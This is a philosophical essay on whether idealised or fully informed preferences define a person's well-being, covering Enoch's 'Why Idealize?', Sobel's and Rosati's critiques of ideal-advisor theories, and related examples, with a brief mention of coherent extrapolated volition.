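# Whether reflection can improve a person's values, and what follows for idealised-preference accounts of what people want

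## Why getting what you want may not be good for you

In philosophy, well-being is what is good for a person. Many theories of well-being centre on the person's own attitudes, holding that things are good for her because she wants, likes or values them. The simplest of these says that well-being is just getting what one wants, but people want things that turn out badly for them. Many philosophers respond that the wants that matter are a person's idealised preferences, which are those she would have if she knew more and reasoned better. A rival response starts from a person's values, the things she cares about in a lasting way, and holds that valuing brings with it standards by which she can improve her values.

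Well-being is narrower than goodness in general. Heathwood (2014) points out in *Subjective theories of well-being* that a person can lead a morally upright life that does her no good. Some people also believe that a beautiful object makes the world better even if nobody ever sees it, which would be a good that benefits no one. Conversely, a wicked man may be very well off, and it may be a pity that he is. Calling someone well off therefore doesn't praise her character or her life's work.

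Theories of well-being are also about what is good in itself, not just useful. Winning the lottery is good for the winner because of what the money buys, and even a college education or a holiday may matter only for what it leads to. People likewise want some things for their own sake and others as a means. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, imagines a woman who wants snow in the mountains only because she plans to ski there. The snow falls, but it does her no good because she has had to cancel her trip. Most desire theorists therefore count only what a person wants for its own sake. Heathwood is not sure even this is right, because a father who longs to see straight A's on his son's report card may want them only as a means to something else, yet getting them seems good for him.

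### The simple desire theory

Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, sets out the simplest version in three parts. Whenever a person gets something she wants for its own sake, that is good in itself for her, and whenever she fails to get it, that is bad in itself for her. The size of the good or the harm equals the strength of the desire. The value of a life, for the person who lives it, is the sum of the goods minus the sum of the harms:

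*W* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + …) − (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

where each *s* is the strength of a satisfied desire and each *f* the strength of a frustrated one. Someone with one satisfied desire of strength 10 and two frustrated desires of strength 3 stands at 10 − 6 = 4. Heathwood adds that the wanting and the getting must overlap in time. Fame that arrives after a person has stopped caring about it adds nothing to the sum.

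The theory puts no limit on what a person may want, and it does not require her to feel fulfilled or even to learn that she got her wish. Derek Parfit raises a well-known objection to this last feature in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If I meet a stranger with an apparently fatal disease, hope she is cured and never hear of her again, the theory implies that her cure makes my life go better. Heathwood, who defends the simple theory against most other complaints, thinks that this one probably refutes it. Barrett (2025) tries to answer it in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*. The cases that gave rise to idealised preferences raise a separate worry, that people may want the wrong things.

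### A marriage, a fruit and a drug

In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart. She does not know that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be doomed and unsatisfying. If she marries him, she gets what she wants and is worse off for it. Her desire rests on a false picture of the marriage, but the simple theory does not discount desires for that reason.

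Heathwood gives the best reply on the simple theorist's behalf, which is to distinguish what is good in itself from what is good all things considered. In his example, a thirsty man wants to drink from a river, unaware that it is polluted. If he drinks, he falls ill, and the illness frustrates many of his other desires. The simple theory therefore implies, correctly, that his life goes better overall if he stays thirsty. But if his life ended a few minutes after the choice, before any illness began, it would have gone better for him if he drank. So the desire was bad for him only because satisfying it frustrated his other desires.

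The same reasoning covers the marriage. An unhappy marriage frustrates much else that the woman wants, and once she no longer wants to be married to this man, being married to him no longer benefits her. The theorist can reach this verdict without asking what she would have wanted had she been better informed. That is a real strength of the theory, but the marriage then counts as bad for her only while she continues to want the things it denies her. Suppose she slowly gives up hoping for affection or conversation. Fewer of her desires are then frustrated, and on the simple theory her life improves. Philosophers call such cases adaptive preferences, and Heathwood concedes that the desire theory may be unable to explain what is unfortunate about them.

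Sobel's other case involves a missing desire instead. Someone has never tasted pineapple and has no desire to, though she would love it. Her indifference hardly shows that eating pineapple would do her no good. The simple theorist has no desire to criticise here for getting in the way of her others, but can still reply that once she is eating the pineapple, she wants the taste to go on, and that this new desire is satisfied while she eats. Heathwood reasons similarly about a man who likes Muzak and mashed potatoes and his twin, who likes Mozart and fine cooking. The twin may well be better off, because his tastes are less likely to bore him and his desires, once formed, are stronger.

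On this answer, pineapple benefits a person by creating a desire and then satisfying it, so anything else that reliably does both should benefit her too. Parfit's best-known case against the simple theory is an addictive drug. One injection makes a person an addict for life, and she wakes every morning with an extremely strong desire for another. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself. It would become very painful if she had to wait more than an hour, but Parfit gives her ample supplies, so she never does. The injections and their after-effects are also neither pleasant nor painful, and she spends the rest of each day as she does now. On the simple theory she gains a large benefit every morning and ought to welcome the offer, but Parfit expected that very few people would.

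She may wish that she had never become an addict. *Well-Being and the Priority of Values* (Raibley 2010) recounts that Parfit anticipated this objection. Her regrets count against the drug, but they are likely to be weaker than her morning cravings. If the craving has strength 10 and the regret strength 2, each day still brings a net gain of 8. The reply that worked for the polluted river is little help here, because Parfit stipulates that the drug frustrates almost none of her other desires.

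Parfit's own remedy was to count only a person's desires about her life as a whole, or about some large part of it. She can want a life without the addiction even if life with it would satisfy more of her desires. Heathwood objects that some people and animals have no desires of the kind Parfit counts, yet their lives can surely go well or badly.

Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, tries a different repair by separating two senses of "want". Justin Gosling described a man who longs for a walk in the country but goes, with a sinking heart, to sit with a depressed friend. In one sense the man must have wanted most to visit the friend, because he freely chose to. In another sense he had no desire to go, because the prospect didn't appeal to him. Heathwood argues that only the second kind of wanting, being genuinely attracted to something, bears on well-being. Parfit's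 addict seems to feel no enthusiasm for her injection. She is merely disposed to take it, so on this view taking it does her no good. If the injection did appeal to her, Heathwood says, the drug would benefit her, and giving it to her would be much like introducing her to a new food such as pineapple.

I think this is the most the simple theorist can do with the case, and it is a good deal.

It excludes the numb craving from the sum but still counts many vivid wants that have little to do with what a person cares about. Raibley mentions a diner irritated that the waiter has not brought the ketchup, and a furious driver bent on revenge. Both want something intensely, and on the simple theory both gain a great deal when they get it. A defender can answer that such moments are short and add little to a whole life. Even so, the intensity of a desire looks like a poor measure of how much its object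 matters to the person.

Most desire theorists have concluded that desires need correcting before they count. Murphy (1999), who defends the simple theory, describes a remarkable consensus among them that the relevant desires are those a person would have in improved circumstances, which always include better information.

### Why not leave her attitudes out of it?

Objective theories of well-being avoid this problem more directly. According to these theories, at least some things are good for a person whatever her attitude to them, usually including knowledge, friendship, health and freedom. An objectivist can say that the doomed marriage lacks the goods that make a marriage worth having, and that a daily injection supplies nothing of value. Objectivists can also easily explain cases that are difficult for their opponents. Thomas Nagel imagined an intelligent adult who suffers a brain injury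 and is left with the mental condition of a contented infant, with a custodian to meet every remaining desire. Most people regard this as a grave misfortune for the patient, even though the patient does not mind it.

A case from Heathwood illustrates a problem for the objective approach. Henry reads a philosophy book that lists knowledge among the things that are good for everyone, so he works through an entomology textbook and learns a vast amount about insects. The knowledge has no practical use for him, and he does not care that he has it and never will. Heathwood expects most readers to say that it has not made his life better. Removing knowledge from the list would not solve the problem, since someone else could be just as indifferent to her extra freedom. Hybrid theories combine the two approaches, counting a thing as good for a person only if it has value of its own and she has a favourable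 attitude to it.

Henry's case supports subjectivism about well-being, the view that things are good for a person because of her own attitudes to them. Nearly everyone wants friendship, so an objectivist and a subjectivist may agree that friendship is good for nearly everyone. But the subjectivist also claims, as Sobel explains, that a person's desires make things good for her, rather than merely matching what was already good for her.

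Subjectivism draws on a more modest idea, that what is good for a person must be something she can care about. This is the resonance requirement, which many authors call internalism. In its most quoted statement, from 1986, Peter Railton wrote that it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to suppose that it might leave her wholly unmoved. Connie Rosati later defended the requirement most fully. Hybrid theories can also meet it, so accepting it does not commit one to subjectivism. It also does not favour a person's present desires over corrected ones. Railton asked only that she would find the thing attractive to some degree "at least if" she were rational and aware, a condition that can matter a great deal.

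L. W. Sumner argues in *The Subjectivity of Welfare* that a theory of welfare has to account for the fact that welfare is the value of a life for the individual who lives it. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), Sumner turned this into a test, which requires a theory to make a person's well-being depend on what she cares about and regards as mattering. Raibley argues that the simple desire theory fails this test, because the addict satisfies her desire for the drug each morning although nothing that matters to her has gone any better. If Raibley is right, a theorist can object to the simple theory on subjectivist grounds, without first deciding which things are worth wanting.

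Some philosophers doubt the resonance requirement. Sarch (2011), in *Internalism about a person's good*, argues that none of Rosati's five independent arguments for it succeeds. Sarch accepts Rosati's reasons for preferring a "two-tier" formulation, which asks what an improved version of the person would care about on her behalf, and also whether the person herself, thinking normally well, would care about that. But Sarch argues that no substantive theory of well-being is consistent with this formulation. If Sarch is right, subjectivists cannot use the requirement as a premise against their opponents, and must rest more of their case on reactions to examples like Henry.

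Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, regards Sarch's criticisms as important and proposes a weaker requirement. Hawkins's example is Samia, a newspaper writer who gets no pleasure from writing, feels depressed and drained by it, and sees no value in it beyond the pay. It is very hard to believe that writing is good in itself for Samia as she now is. Hawkins therefore requires that a person respond favourably to a good, or have a continuing attachment to it, at the time she has it. If she is unaware of it, it must be true that she would have responded favourably had she been aware. She need not have wanted it beforehand. Pineapple passes this test because the person likes it when she eats it. Hawkins accepts that a person's best choice may be one she cannot yet recognise as good, particularly when the benefits would come only after a great change in her.

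This creates a dilemma for subjectivists. If they base what is good for a person on her actual attitudes, their account will reflect her mistakes about the marriage and her ignorance of the pineapple. Correcting her attitudes may not help because, as Raibley notes, her better-informed counterpart might differ from her so much that the counterpart's preferences are not a reliable guide to what is good for her.

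## Accounts that appeal to idealised preferences

Accounts that correct a person's attitudes before counting them share a common form:

*X* is good for *A* if and only if, and because, *A* would have attitude *P* toward *X* in conditions *C*.

On these accounts, pineapple is good for a person who has never tasted it, because she would want it if she knew the taste. The word "because" makes the accounts subjectivist, since an objectivist could agree that pineapple is good for her and that she would want it, but not that the second fact explains the first. The simple desire theory also fits the form, with desire as the attitude *P* and the person's present state as the condition *C*.

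### What each account corrects

Sobel traces the approach to John Stuart Mill's idea that the better of two pleasures is the one people prefer once they know both. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian moral philosopher, stated the approach more precisely. The table lists his version alongside five influential later ones.

| Account | What it explains | Attitude *P* | Conditions *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry Sidgwick, *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) | a person's good | desire | a perfect forecast, in feeling as well as in fact, of what having *X* would be like |
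| Richard Brandt, *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) | which desires are rational, and so what is good for a person | desire | repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant available facts |
| John Harsanyi, *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1982) | which preferences count in judging social welfare | preference | all the relevant facts, the most careful reasoning and a state of mind suited to rational choice |
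| Peter Railton, *Facts and Values* (1986) | a person's good | wanting one's actual self to want or pursue *X* | full and vivid knowledge of oneself and one's circumstances, with no errors of reasoning |
| David Lewis, *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) | what is valuable | desiring to desire *X* | the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with *X* |
| Michael Smith, *The Moral Problem* (1994) | what a person has reason to do | wanting one's actual self to do *X* | no false beliefs, all relevant true beliefs and a coherent set of desires |

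Lewis and Smith were not writing about well-being in particular, but their accounts have the same structure as the others and face the same challenge.

Sidgwick's forecast includes what outcomes would feel like as well as the facts about them. The woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart might believe a friend who warned her that the couple would quarrel, and still have no idea what ten years of quarrelling would be like. Sidgwick observed that this definition of a person's good involves only facts, actual or hypothetical, and no judgement of value. But he then chose to define her good as what she would desire if her desires were in harmony with reason, which does involve a judgement about how people ought to desire.

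Brandt turned to psychology for a way to keep such judgements out. Suppose that a dog bit a woman when she was four and she has avoided dogs ever since. Brandt would have her vividly and repeatedly bring to mind the relevant facts, such as how few dogs ever bite anyone, at moments when they bear on what she is about to do. Nobody may praise, shame or reward her, because only facts and logic are allowed to influence her. Brandt called this procedure cognitive psychotherapy. He considered a desire or aversion irrational if the procedure would extinguish it, and rational if it would survive the procedure or arise from it. He accepted that some desires from early childhood might survive any amount of exposure to the facts, and counted those as rational.

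But repetition can also change desires by frightening people. A woman who pictures a motorway crash in detail every morning may lose her wish to drive to her sister's house, even though she learned nothing new after the first morning. Brandt's test cannot easily distinguish the desires she would lose through learning from those she would lose through fear.

The economist Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which show in her behaviour, from her true preferences, which are those she would have without the influence of factual mistakes, careless reasoning or strong emotion. He also proposed to leave out antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy or malice. In his view, these deserve no weight when a society decides what to do, even if the person who has them knows all the facts and reasons flawlessly. Fumagalli (2025) notes in *A Defence of Informed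 Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* that some philosophers resist this exclusion because what is good for a person is a separate question from what is morally good.

Lewis's condition is narrower than Harsanyi's or Railton's. It requires a person to be able to imagine the taste of pineapple, for example, and knowing the fruit's chemistry is not enough and may not be necessary. Smith's condition is the most demanding because it also requires a fully rational person's desires to fit together, as the parts of a good theory do. Smith expected fully rational people to come to want the same things for anyone in given circumstances, which few subjectivists believe.

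### What the improved self wants for the actual self

The accounts also differ in which hypothetical desires they appeal to. Sidgwick, Brandt and Harsanyi ask what the person would want in the improved conditions, while Railton asks what her improved self, the ideal advisor, would want for her as she actually is.

Railton's own example comes from *Moral Realism*, another 1986 paper. Lonnie is travelling abroad, feels miserable and craves a tall glass of milk. He is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would make things worse because it is hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids instead.

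It hardly matters here whether one asks what the informed Lonnie would drink or what he would recommend, but it matters a great deal when a person's good depends on her limitations. Suppose a woman does not know whether she carries an inherited disease, and a test would let her plan her life. Her fully informed self already knows the result and has no use for the test. If her good were whatever that self wanted for itself, the test would do her no good. But her informed self would surely want *her* to take it.

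Smith drew the same lesson about reasons for action, with a case that Jurjako (2026) retells in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*. A squash player has lost so badly that he is tempted to hit his opponent with the racket. His fully rational self, in the same position, would walk over and shake the winner's hand. If the actual player did the same, he might get close enough to lash out. A rational advisor who knew about his rage would tell him to leave the court politely. Smith called these the example model and the advice model, and preferred the second. Fumagalli reports that even leading critics of ideal advisors regard the advice model as an improvement, since it does not assume that a person and her informed counterpart have the same interests.

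Lewis changes the attitude in another way, by taking valuing something to be desiring to desire it. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to be rid of that want, and for Lewis the second desire is the relevant one. Sobel notes Smith's objection that a theorist who starts from desires has no evident reason to favour a desire about desires over whichever desire is stronger. A similar worry applies to the choice of conditions.

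### Actual, informed and ideal preferences

Fumagalli sorts these theories into three kinds by how much they correct a person's preferences. Actual preferences are those a person has when she chooses. Informed preferences are those she can form from accurate information and considered judgement about her options. Ideal preferences are those she would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities, a formula Fumagalli takes from Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler. Informed and ideal preferences are both idealised, to different degrees.

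Theories of informed and of ideal preferences both impose information conditions, which concern how well a person's preferences reflect the facts about her options, and consistency conditions, which concern how her preferences relate to one another. The usual example of a consistency condition is transitivity, which requires that if she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, she also prefers tea to water. Theorists impose both sorts of condition because someone can rank her options consistently on the basis of false beliefs, or know everything about them and still have intransitive preferences.

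Theories of ideal preferences require complete information and full consistency. Theories of informed preferences require less, and Fumagalli, who defends them, thinks the amount may vary with the person and the choice, as choosing a sandwich takes less knowledge than choosing a spouse. Fumagalli regards the ideal version as extreme and untenable, partly because the improved person might be too unlike the actual one, a worry Raibley shares.

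The moderate version avoids some of that trouble, but the theorist still has to say how much information is enough. A theorist who answers "enough for a person to prefer what is actually good for her" already has a view of what is good for her and no longer needs her preferences to settle it. The economists Ben McQuillin and Robert Sugden object that even "complete information" and "unlimited cognition" are inescapably normative ideas. David Enoch developed this kind of suspicion into a general argument.

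### If the watch made the time

Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) is about every theory on which the attitudes people would have under improved conditions determine what is good, right or reasonable. Its argument, applied to well-being, is as follows.

1. A theorist who replaces a person's actual attitudes with improved ones needs a reason for doing so.
2. The natural reason for improving a procedure is that it will then track more reliably a fact that does not depend on it.
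3. According to subjectivists, what is good for a person does depend on her attitudes.
4. So subjectivists cannot appeal to the natural reason.
5. No other reason is both good and compatible with subjectivism.

Therefore subjectivists have no good reason to improve her attitudes, and the improvement is ad hoc.

Enoch supports the first premise by looking at what attracts people to subjectivism. Railton wanted a person's good to be something that would not leave her indifferent. The philosopher Bernard Williams held that her reasons for acting must be able to explain what she does. Enoch takes both ideas to be about the person as she is, and so thinks subjectivists start from her actual attitudes and turn to improved ones only when the actual ones give the wrong answers.

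People replace a watch's battery and have its mechanism cleaned because the time does not depend on what the watch shows, and a watch in good order is more likely to show the right time. If the watch instead determined the time, so that it was noon whenever the watch showed noon, the watch would be right even with a dying battery. Accuracy would then give no reason to replace the battery. A subjectivist who thinks that a person's wants make things good for her seems to have no similar reason to idealise those wants.

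The fifth premise is the most open to challenge, because Enoch supports it by elimination. Sobel distinguishes four rationales that Enoch considers. The first is the natural one, which subjectivists must give up once they say that attitudes make things good.

Another argument for idealising preferences is that idealised preferences give the right verdicts in the marriage and pineapple cases, where actual preferences give the wrong ones. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but replies that one could construct many theories to give the same verdicts, and that a theory needs something else to recommend it.

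Lewis suggested a third rationale, based on how people already reason. When someone is unsure whether a career would be good for her, she tries to imagine it fully, and she trusts her wants more when she knows what she is choosing. On this view, idealisation only extends what sensible people do. Enoch agrees that people reason this way, but he explains it by their ordinary assumption, right or wrong, that value is there to be discovered. They imagine a career carefully because they think this helps them discover its value. The practice therefore does not support the claim that the resulting wants *make* the career good.

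The last rationale is revisionary. A subjectivist can admit that ordinary thought treats value as independent of us, maintain that this is a mistake, and propose to keep the practice without the mistake. Enoch concedes that his argument does not count against this rationale. This is a large concession because, as Sobel points out, Lewis, Brandt, Williams and Railton all offered their theories in a revisionary spirit. Lewis explicitly allowed that, strictly speaking, nothing may perfectly deserve the name of value, though some things deserve it well enough. Enoch's argument therefore applies most strongly to subjectivists who claim to describe what people already mean.

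### A fair tasting of ice cream

Sobel accepts the revisionary defence but thinks subjectivists have a better one, which Enoch overlooks. A careful tester who wanted to find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best would have her clean her palate between flavours, make sure she was equally hungry for each, and vary the order in case the taste of toothpaste spoiled the first spoonful. These precautions are meant to let her know what each flavour is like to eat. They don't require any view about which flavour ought to win, and the tester can run the whole test blind.

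Sobel argues that idealisation has the same purpose. Before the procedure starts, there is already an ordinary fact about what an option would be like as part of the person's life, which is not a fact about what is good for her. If she forms a desire without knowing this fact, she in a sense desires the option as she falsely imagines it. The woman who wants to marry her sweetheart wants a happy marriage to a man who suits her, which this marriage would not be. If a person benefits by getting what she wants, it seems fair to ask whether she really wants this option or something else that she has mistaken for it.

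The example of an election supports Sobel here. The votes make one candidate the winner, rather than revealing who had already won. Election officials still have good reason to design a ballot that makes clear which box belongs to which candidate. So even when a procedure settles a matter rather than tracking an existing fact, there can be a reason to make sure that participants know what they are choosing. The second premise of Enoch's argument may describe the most familiar reason for improving a procedure, but not the only one.

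Someone might reply that the taster wanted an enjoyable flavour all along, and that she only learned from the test which flavour that was. Information would then help her satisfy a desire she already had, and the theorist would not need to invoke hypothetical desires. Donald Hubin takes this view, and treats a person's disappointment on getting what she thought she wanted as a sign that she never wanted it for its own sake. Regan Reitsma says something similar about Williams's example of a man who wants a gin and tonic and unknowingly holds a glass of petrol. On Reitsma's view, the man has no decisive reason to drink it, because petrol would not satisfy the desire he actually has.

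Sobel answers that Enoch cannot use this reply, since Enoch also demands a rationale from Hubin for counting some actual desires and not others. This is a fair response to Enoch, but it does not refute Hubin's position. Jurjako goes further and argues that Reitsma relies on idealisation after all, because working out what it is advisable for the man to do requires considering what someone who knew about the petrol would advise. That is plausible for the petrol but less so for the pineapple, unless everyone who has never tried pineapple already has a general desire for tastes they would enjoy.

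Sobel also rejects Enoch's claim that actual desires are the natural starting point. Visitors to a town ask the locals which restaurants are good, and it would be strange for a visitor to refuse to ask because the desires she would form in response seemed alien to her. Some of a person's actual desires do seem alien to her. An addict may hate his craving but feel no distance from the desires he would have if he knew more. If subjectivists want a person's good to engage her, counting every actual desire is a poor way to achieve that.

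Enoch was not persuaded, and *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* begins by observing that philosophers who explain normative facts by our responses usually privilege some of our actual responses rather than counting them all. Sobel's defence leaves room for dispute about which ones to privilege. Showing that informed desires fit their objects better does not show that this fit gives them authority over what is good for someone. Desires can also be better or worse in other ways, such as how long they last or how much of a person's life depends on them. Sobel has found a good reason to favour informed desires, which answers the charge that there is none, but a theorist who wants *only* information to count needs a further argument.

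### Colour in normal light

Jurjako (2017), in *Normative Reasons*, answers Enoch differently. On Jurjako's theory of reasons for action, a fact is a reason for someone to do something if and only if she is disposed to do it on the basis of that fact when she is rational. Like the accounts of well-being, this theory makes something normative depend on a person's responses under favourable conditions.

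Jurjako compares reasons with colours. Some philosophers argue from the science of vision that to be green is to look green to ordinary perceivers in normal light, whereas most people think of green as a property that grass has whether or not anyone is looking. The philosophers' definition has to specify normal light because a blue coat may look black under a yellow street lamp, but it is still blue. So a property can depend on people's responses even though some of those responses are wrong. Jurjako concludes that idealisation serves a purpose even if there is no independent fact to track, because it separates how things are from how they seem.

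The comparison is a more concrete version of the revisionary defence, which Enoch had already conceded. Jurjako adds a second argument for people who do not want to revise anything. Several studies of ordinary moral judgement suggest that people are not clearly committed to objective moral facts. If so, Enoch is wrong to suppose that ordinary thought about reasons makes sense only on that assumption.

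Tanyi (2026), in *Naturalism, Normativity, and Reasons*, doubts both arguments. Tanyi thinks people lost little by giving up the belief that colours belong to objects themselves, because they never held it very deeply. The belief that some things count in favour of an action regardless of anyone's attitudes is held much more deeply, and giving it up might amount to abolishing reasons rather than revising what we think about them. Tanyi adds that scientists can say fairly easily what normal light is, while philosophers disagree sharply about what rationality is. The studies mostly concern whether morality is objective, and reaching a conclusion about reasons in general takes several further steps. Jurjako replies that the studies need only show that ordinary thought is neutral, since that already undercuts Enoch's claim.

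Tanyi's first point has less force for well-being than for morality. Many people would be disturbed to learn that cruelty is wrong only because of how they respond to it, but much less disturbed to learn that pineapple is good for someone only because she would like it. Jaffro raises another difficulty in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, arguing that recognising a moral reason is not a response in the way that seeing a colour is. A responsible person recognises a moral reason by considering many moral considerations together. Larger questions about what is good for a person, such as whether to have children, also seem to require considering many things together.

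The comparison with colour also supports correcting people's preferences less than most of the accounts require. John Locke noted in the seventeenth century that blood, which looks red all over to the naked eye, appears under a microscope as a few red globules in a clear liquid. People don't conclude that blood isn't red, because the standard for colour is a normal observer in normal light, not one with better eyesight. If well-being worked in the same way, the standard would be a person who was sober, rested and not badly mistaken about her situation. This standard is much closer to Fumagalli's informed preferences than to Railton's fully informed advisor.

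### Which corrections does accuracy justify?

Sobel's rationale remains the best answer to Enoch for a subjectivist who does not want to be a revisionist. But it only justifies correcting for inaccuracy, and the accounts in the table correct for other things as well.

It clearly covers false beliefs and ignorance about the option itself, as with the marriage and the petrol. It also covers failures of imagination. A person can know that a job involves long periods alone without having a sense of what the solitude would be like, and Sidgwick and Lewis were right to ask for that sense. It covers Brandt's repeated exposure only while a person is still learning what the option is like. After that, more repetition may change her desires without making them more accurate.

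The strong emotions that Harsanyi wanted to remove only sometimes distort people's forecasts. Anger often prevents people from seeing what revenge would be like afterwards, so their desire for it rests on a poor forecast. But a man can want revenge while clearly seeing everything it would involve, and Sobel's argument gives no reason to discount his desire. The argument doesn't support leaving out malice either, so Harsanyi needed a moral argument to exclude it.

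This rationale does not cover consistency. Suppose a woman has lived in each of three flats. She prefers the first to the second for its light, the second to the third for its garden, and the third to the first for its quiet street. Each preference is based on an accurate view of the flats, but together they form a circle, and more information about the flats will not help her decide which preference to give up. A theorist can criticise the circle in other ways, for instance by pointing out that she might pay for a series of exchanges and end up where she started. But that is a new rationale, and Enoch could ask why it should bear on what is good for her, just as he could with the others.

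Conflicts between a person's deepest concerns are harder still. A surgeon wants to take a post at a hospital abroad, but she also wants to be near her father in his last years, and she can't do both. She has worked at the hospital before, and she nursed her mother through a final illness, so she knows well what each choice would be like. A defender of idealised preferences can say that what matters is which whole life she would prefer after imagining both completely. She may well have such a preference, but it will reflect how much weight she gives to her work and to her father. Knowing what each life would be like doesn't tell her whether that is the weight they ought to have, even by her own standards. If she has drifted into putting work first, her informed preference may put work first for that reason alone.

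Smith tries to deal with conflicts like hers by requiring coherence, but Sobel's argument is not enough to justify that requirement, or Lewis's choice of desires about desires. Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of idealisation have overlooked how different its roles in a subjectivist theory can be. The surgeon's case supports this, because correcting her picture of the options is a different task from working out what she most cares about. Any rationale for the second task may have to come from standards internal to valuing rather than from the facts about hospitals and illness.

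Even where accuracy is the right aim, Sobel accepts that it justifies an idealisation only to the extent that the idealisation can give a person an accurate forecast of her options. In earlier work Sobel, along with David Velleman, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb, argued that no single person could have an accurate forecast of all the lives open to her.

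## Whether a fully informed self can speak for the actual person

Someone choosing between two careers may wish she could live both lives before deciding. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes this as the ideal of a bird's-eye view, from which a person would know every life open to her, including how each would seem to her while she lived it. Railton's ideal advisor has such a view. Rosati argues that nobody could have it and that an actual person need not defer to someone who did. Some economists also doubt that there are true preferences underneath a person's mistakes for an advisor to report.

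### Living every life

Sobel's fair tasting of ice cream works because the taster stays much the same from one spoonful to the next. Lives are harder to compare, as Norlin (1995) explains in a review of Rosati's article. Suppose a man can choose between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of resolute obtuseness. Whichever he chooses, he will develop some sensibilities and stifle others. He would have to feel other people's hurts keenly to appreciate the first life from the inside, and barely notice them to appreciate the second. Rosati concludes that an advisor who could fully appreciate both lives would be too changeable to have a personality of his own from which to prefer either.

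Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the full-information approach unworkable and asks how the advisor could have got her knowledge. Sobel holds that some lives can be judged only by someone who has experienced them, so reports such as memoirs and the testimony of friends would not be enough. For example, a childless woman can read a great deal about parenthood without finding out how she would feel about her own child.

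She might instead live the lives one after another, but then each life affects how she experiences the next. Suppose one of them is in a closed religious community where nobody has heard of any other way to live. If she arrives after twenty years as a city lawyer, she cannot find out what it is like to know of no alternatives.

Sobel thinks the most plausible option is for her to live one life, undergo amnesia, live the next, and recover all her memories at the end. But she still has to compare the lives afterwards, and remembering a life can be very unlike living it. When she looks back on her contented years in the community, she already knows about the city. She may find those years touching or stifling, but neither reaction has to match how they felt at the time. Sobel also suspects the procedure might drive her mad. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay on the forum LessWrong,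 notes that stipulating that she stays sane may not help, because anyone who could stay sane through it might be too unlike the actual person to set the standard for her good.

Sobel's critics reject different steps of this argument. *Against utilitarianism*, another LessWrong essay, quotes Anton Tupa, who struggles to see how knowing what something is like is "evaluative in any important sense". Tupa therefore thinks the advisor can judge a life from accurate descriptions, without taking up the point of view of the person living it. Defenders of idealised preferences who follow Sidgwick or Lewis can't easily accept this, because both philosophers required more than a description.

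Stephen Campbell, whom the same essay discusses, lets the advisor compare lives two at a time and asks only that her ranking be accurate, even if it is no more precise than people's rankings of ice cream flavours. That standard seems high enough for most choices between careers or cities. It helps less with the man's choice between sympathy and obtuseness, because each life may look clearly better to the person living it, and accepting an imprecise ranking doesn't settle which of them is right.

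Sobel's objections do the most damage to theories that define a person's good by what an advisor wants, since a definition has to give the right answer in every case. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* applies this point to coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an advanced AI should be guided by what people would want if their preferences were extrapolated in certain ways. The proposal is a method for estimating what is good for people, so it can tolerate some error. The essay considers simulating several versions of a person, extrapolated from different times in her life, and letting them vote and trade like members of a parliament. No version needs to live more than one life or forget anything, but none can compare her own life with all the others, which the essay concedes might be fatal to a definition of the person's good.

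The simplest way to avoid these objections is to require less information. Norlin observes that Rosati's arguments count only against theories that require a person to know everything about her options, and Murphy suggests that a weaker requirement might avoid Sobel's arguments as well. A theorist could require the person to know everything she is capable of knowing, or only what is relevant to the choice she faces.

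Brandt wanted people to represent the relevant facts vividly, but David Velleman pointed out in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988) that they can represent the same facts vividly in different ways, and that these may move them differently. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to have a knee operation that leaves one patient in fifty worse off. She can picture the forty-nine who go hiking again, or the one who never walks properly. Both pictures are vivid and accurate. She may want the operation if she dwells on the hikers, but not if she dwells on the other patient. She already has all the information, so more will not help. A theorist could tell her to picture the outcomes in whatever way leads to the better decision, but that assumes an answer to what is good for her.

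Velleman's point applies equally to accounts on which people improve their values, since a woman who wonders whether to go on caring so much about her career also has to picture it in some particular way. Rosati's and Sobel's arguments about incompatible lives apply less widely, because they count against making a person's good depend on comparing all the lives she could lead. An account based on whether one of her values suits her, or conflicts with another, requires much less than that comparison.

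### Why should she listen?

Rosati's other objection applies even if a fully informed advisor is possible. It starts from the resonance requirement, that what is good for a person must be something she can care about. Norlin illustrates the objection with someone who freely points out his friends' faults. To understand how uncomfortable this makes them, his fully informed advisor has to empathise with them, and may well want him to be gentler. But if he has no empathy himself, he may not care what the advisor wants, and may deny that the advisor is really him. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate dessert because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self wants him to.

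Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, reports that Rosati is not sure how much force there is in the objection that the fully informed advisor may not be the same person as the actual one. In Rosati's view, the two need not be the same person in the ordinary sense, and the advisor's reactions can have authority as long as they address the concerns that made the actual person want a bird's-eye view. But Rosati also worries that becoming fully informed would change someone in many ways at once, and that this person could not be sure it had not given her traits she would find repugnant.

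Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that the changes would be beneficial, and that a person's ideals for herself are already among her motives, so the theory can take account of them. Ideals plausibly count as motives, but to call the changes beneficial, Beaulieu needs a standard of benefit. The informed self's approval is a weak standard, since people who have changed often approve of what they have become. If the standard is instead the actual person's ideals, the theory relies on those ideals for much of what information was supposed to provide.

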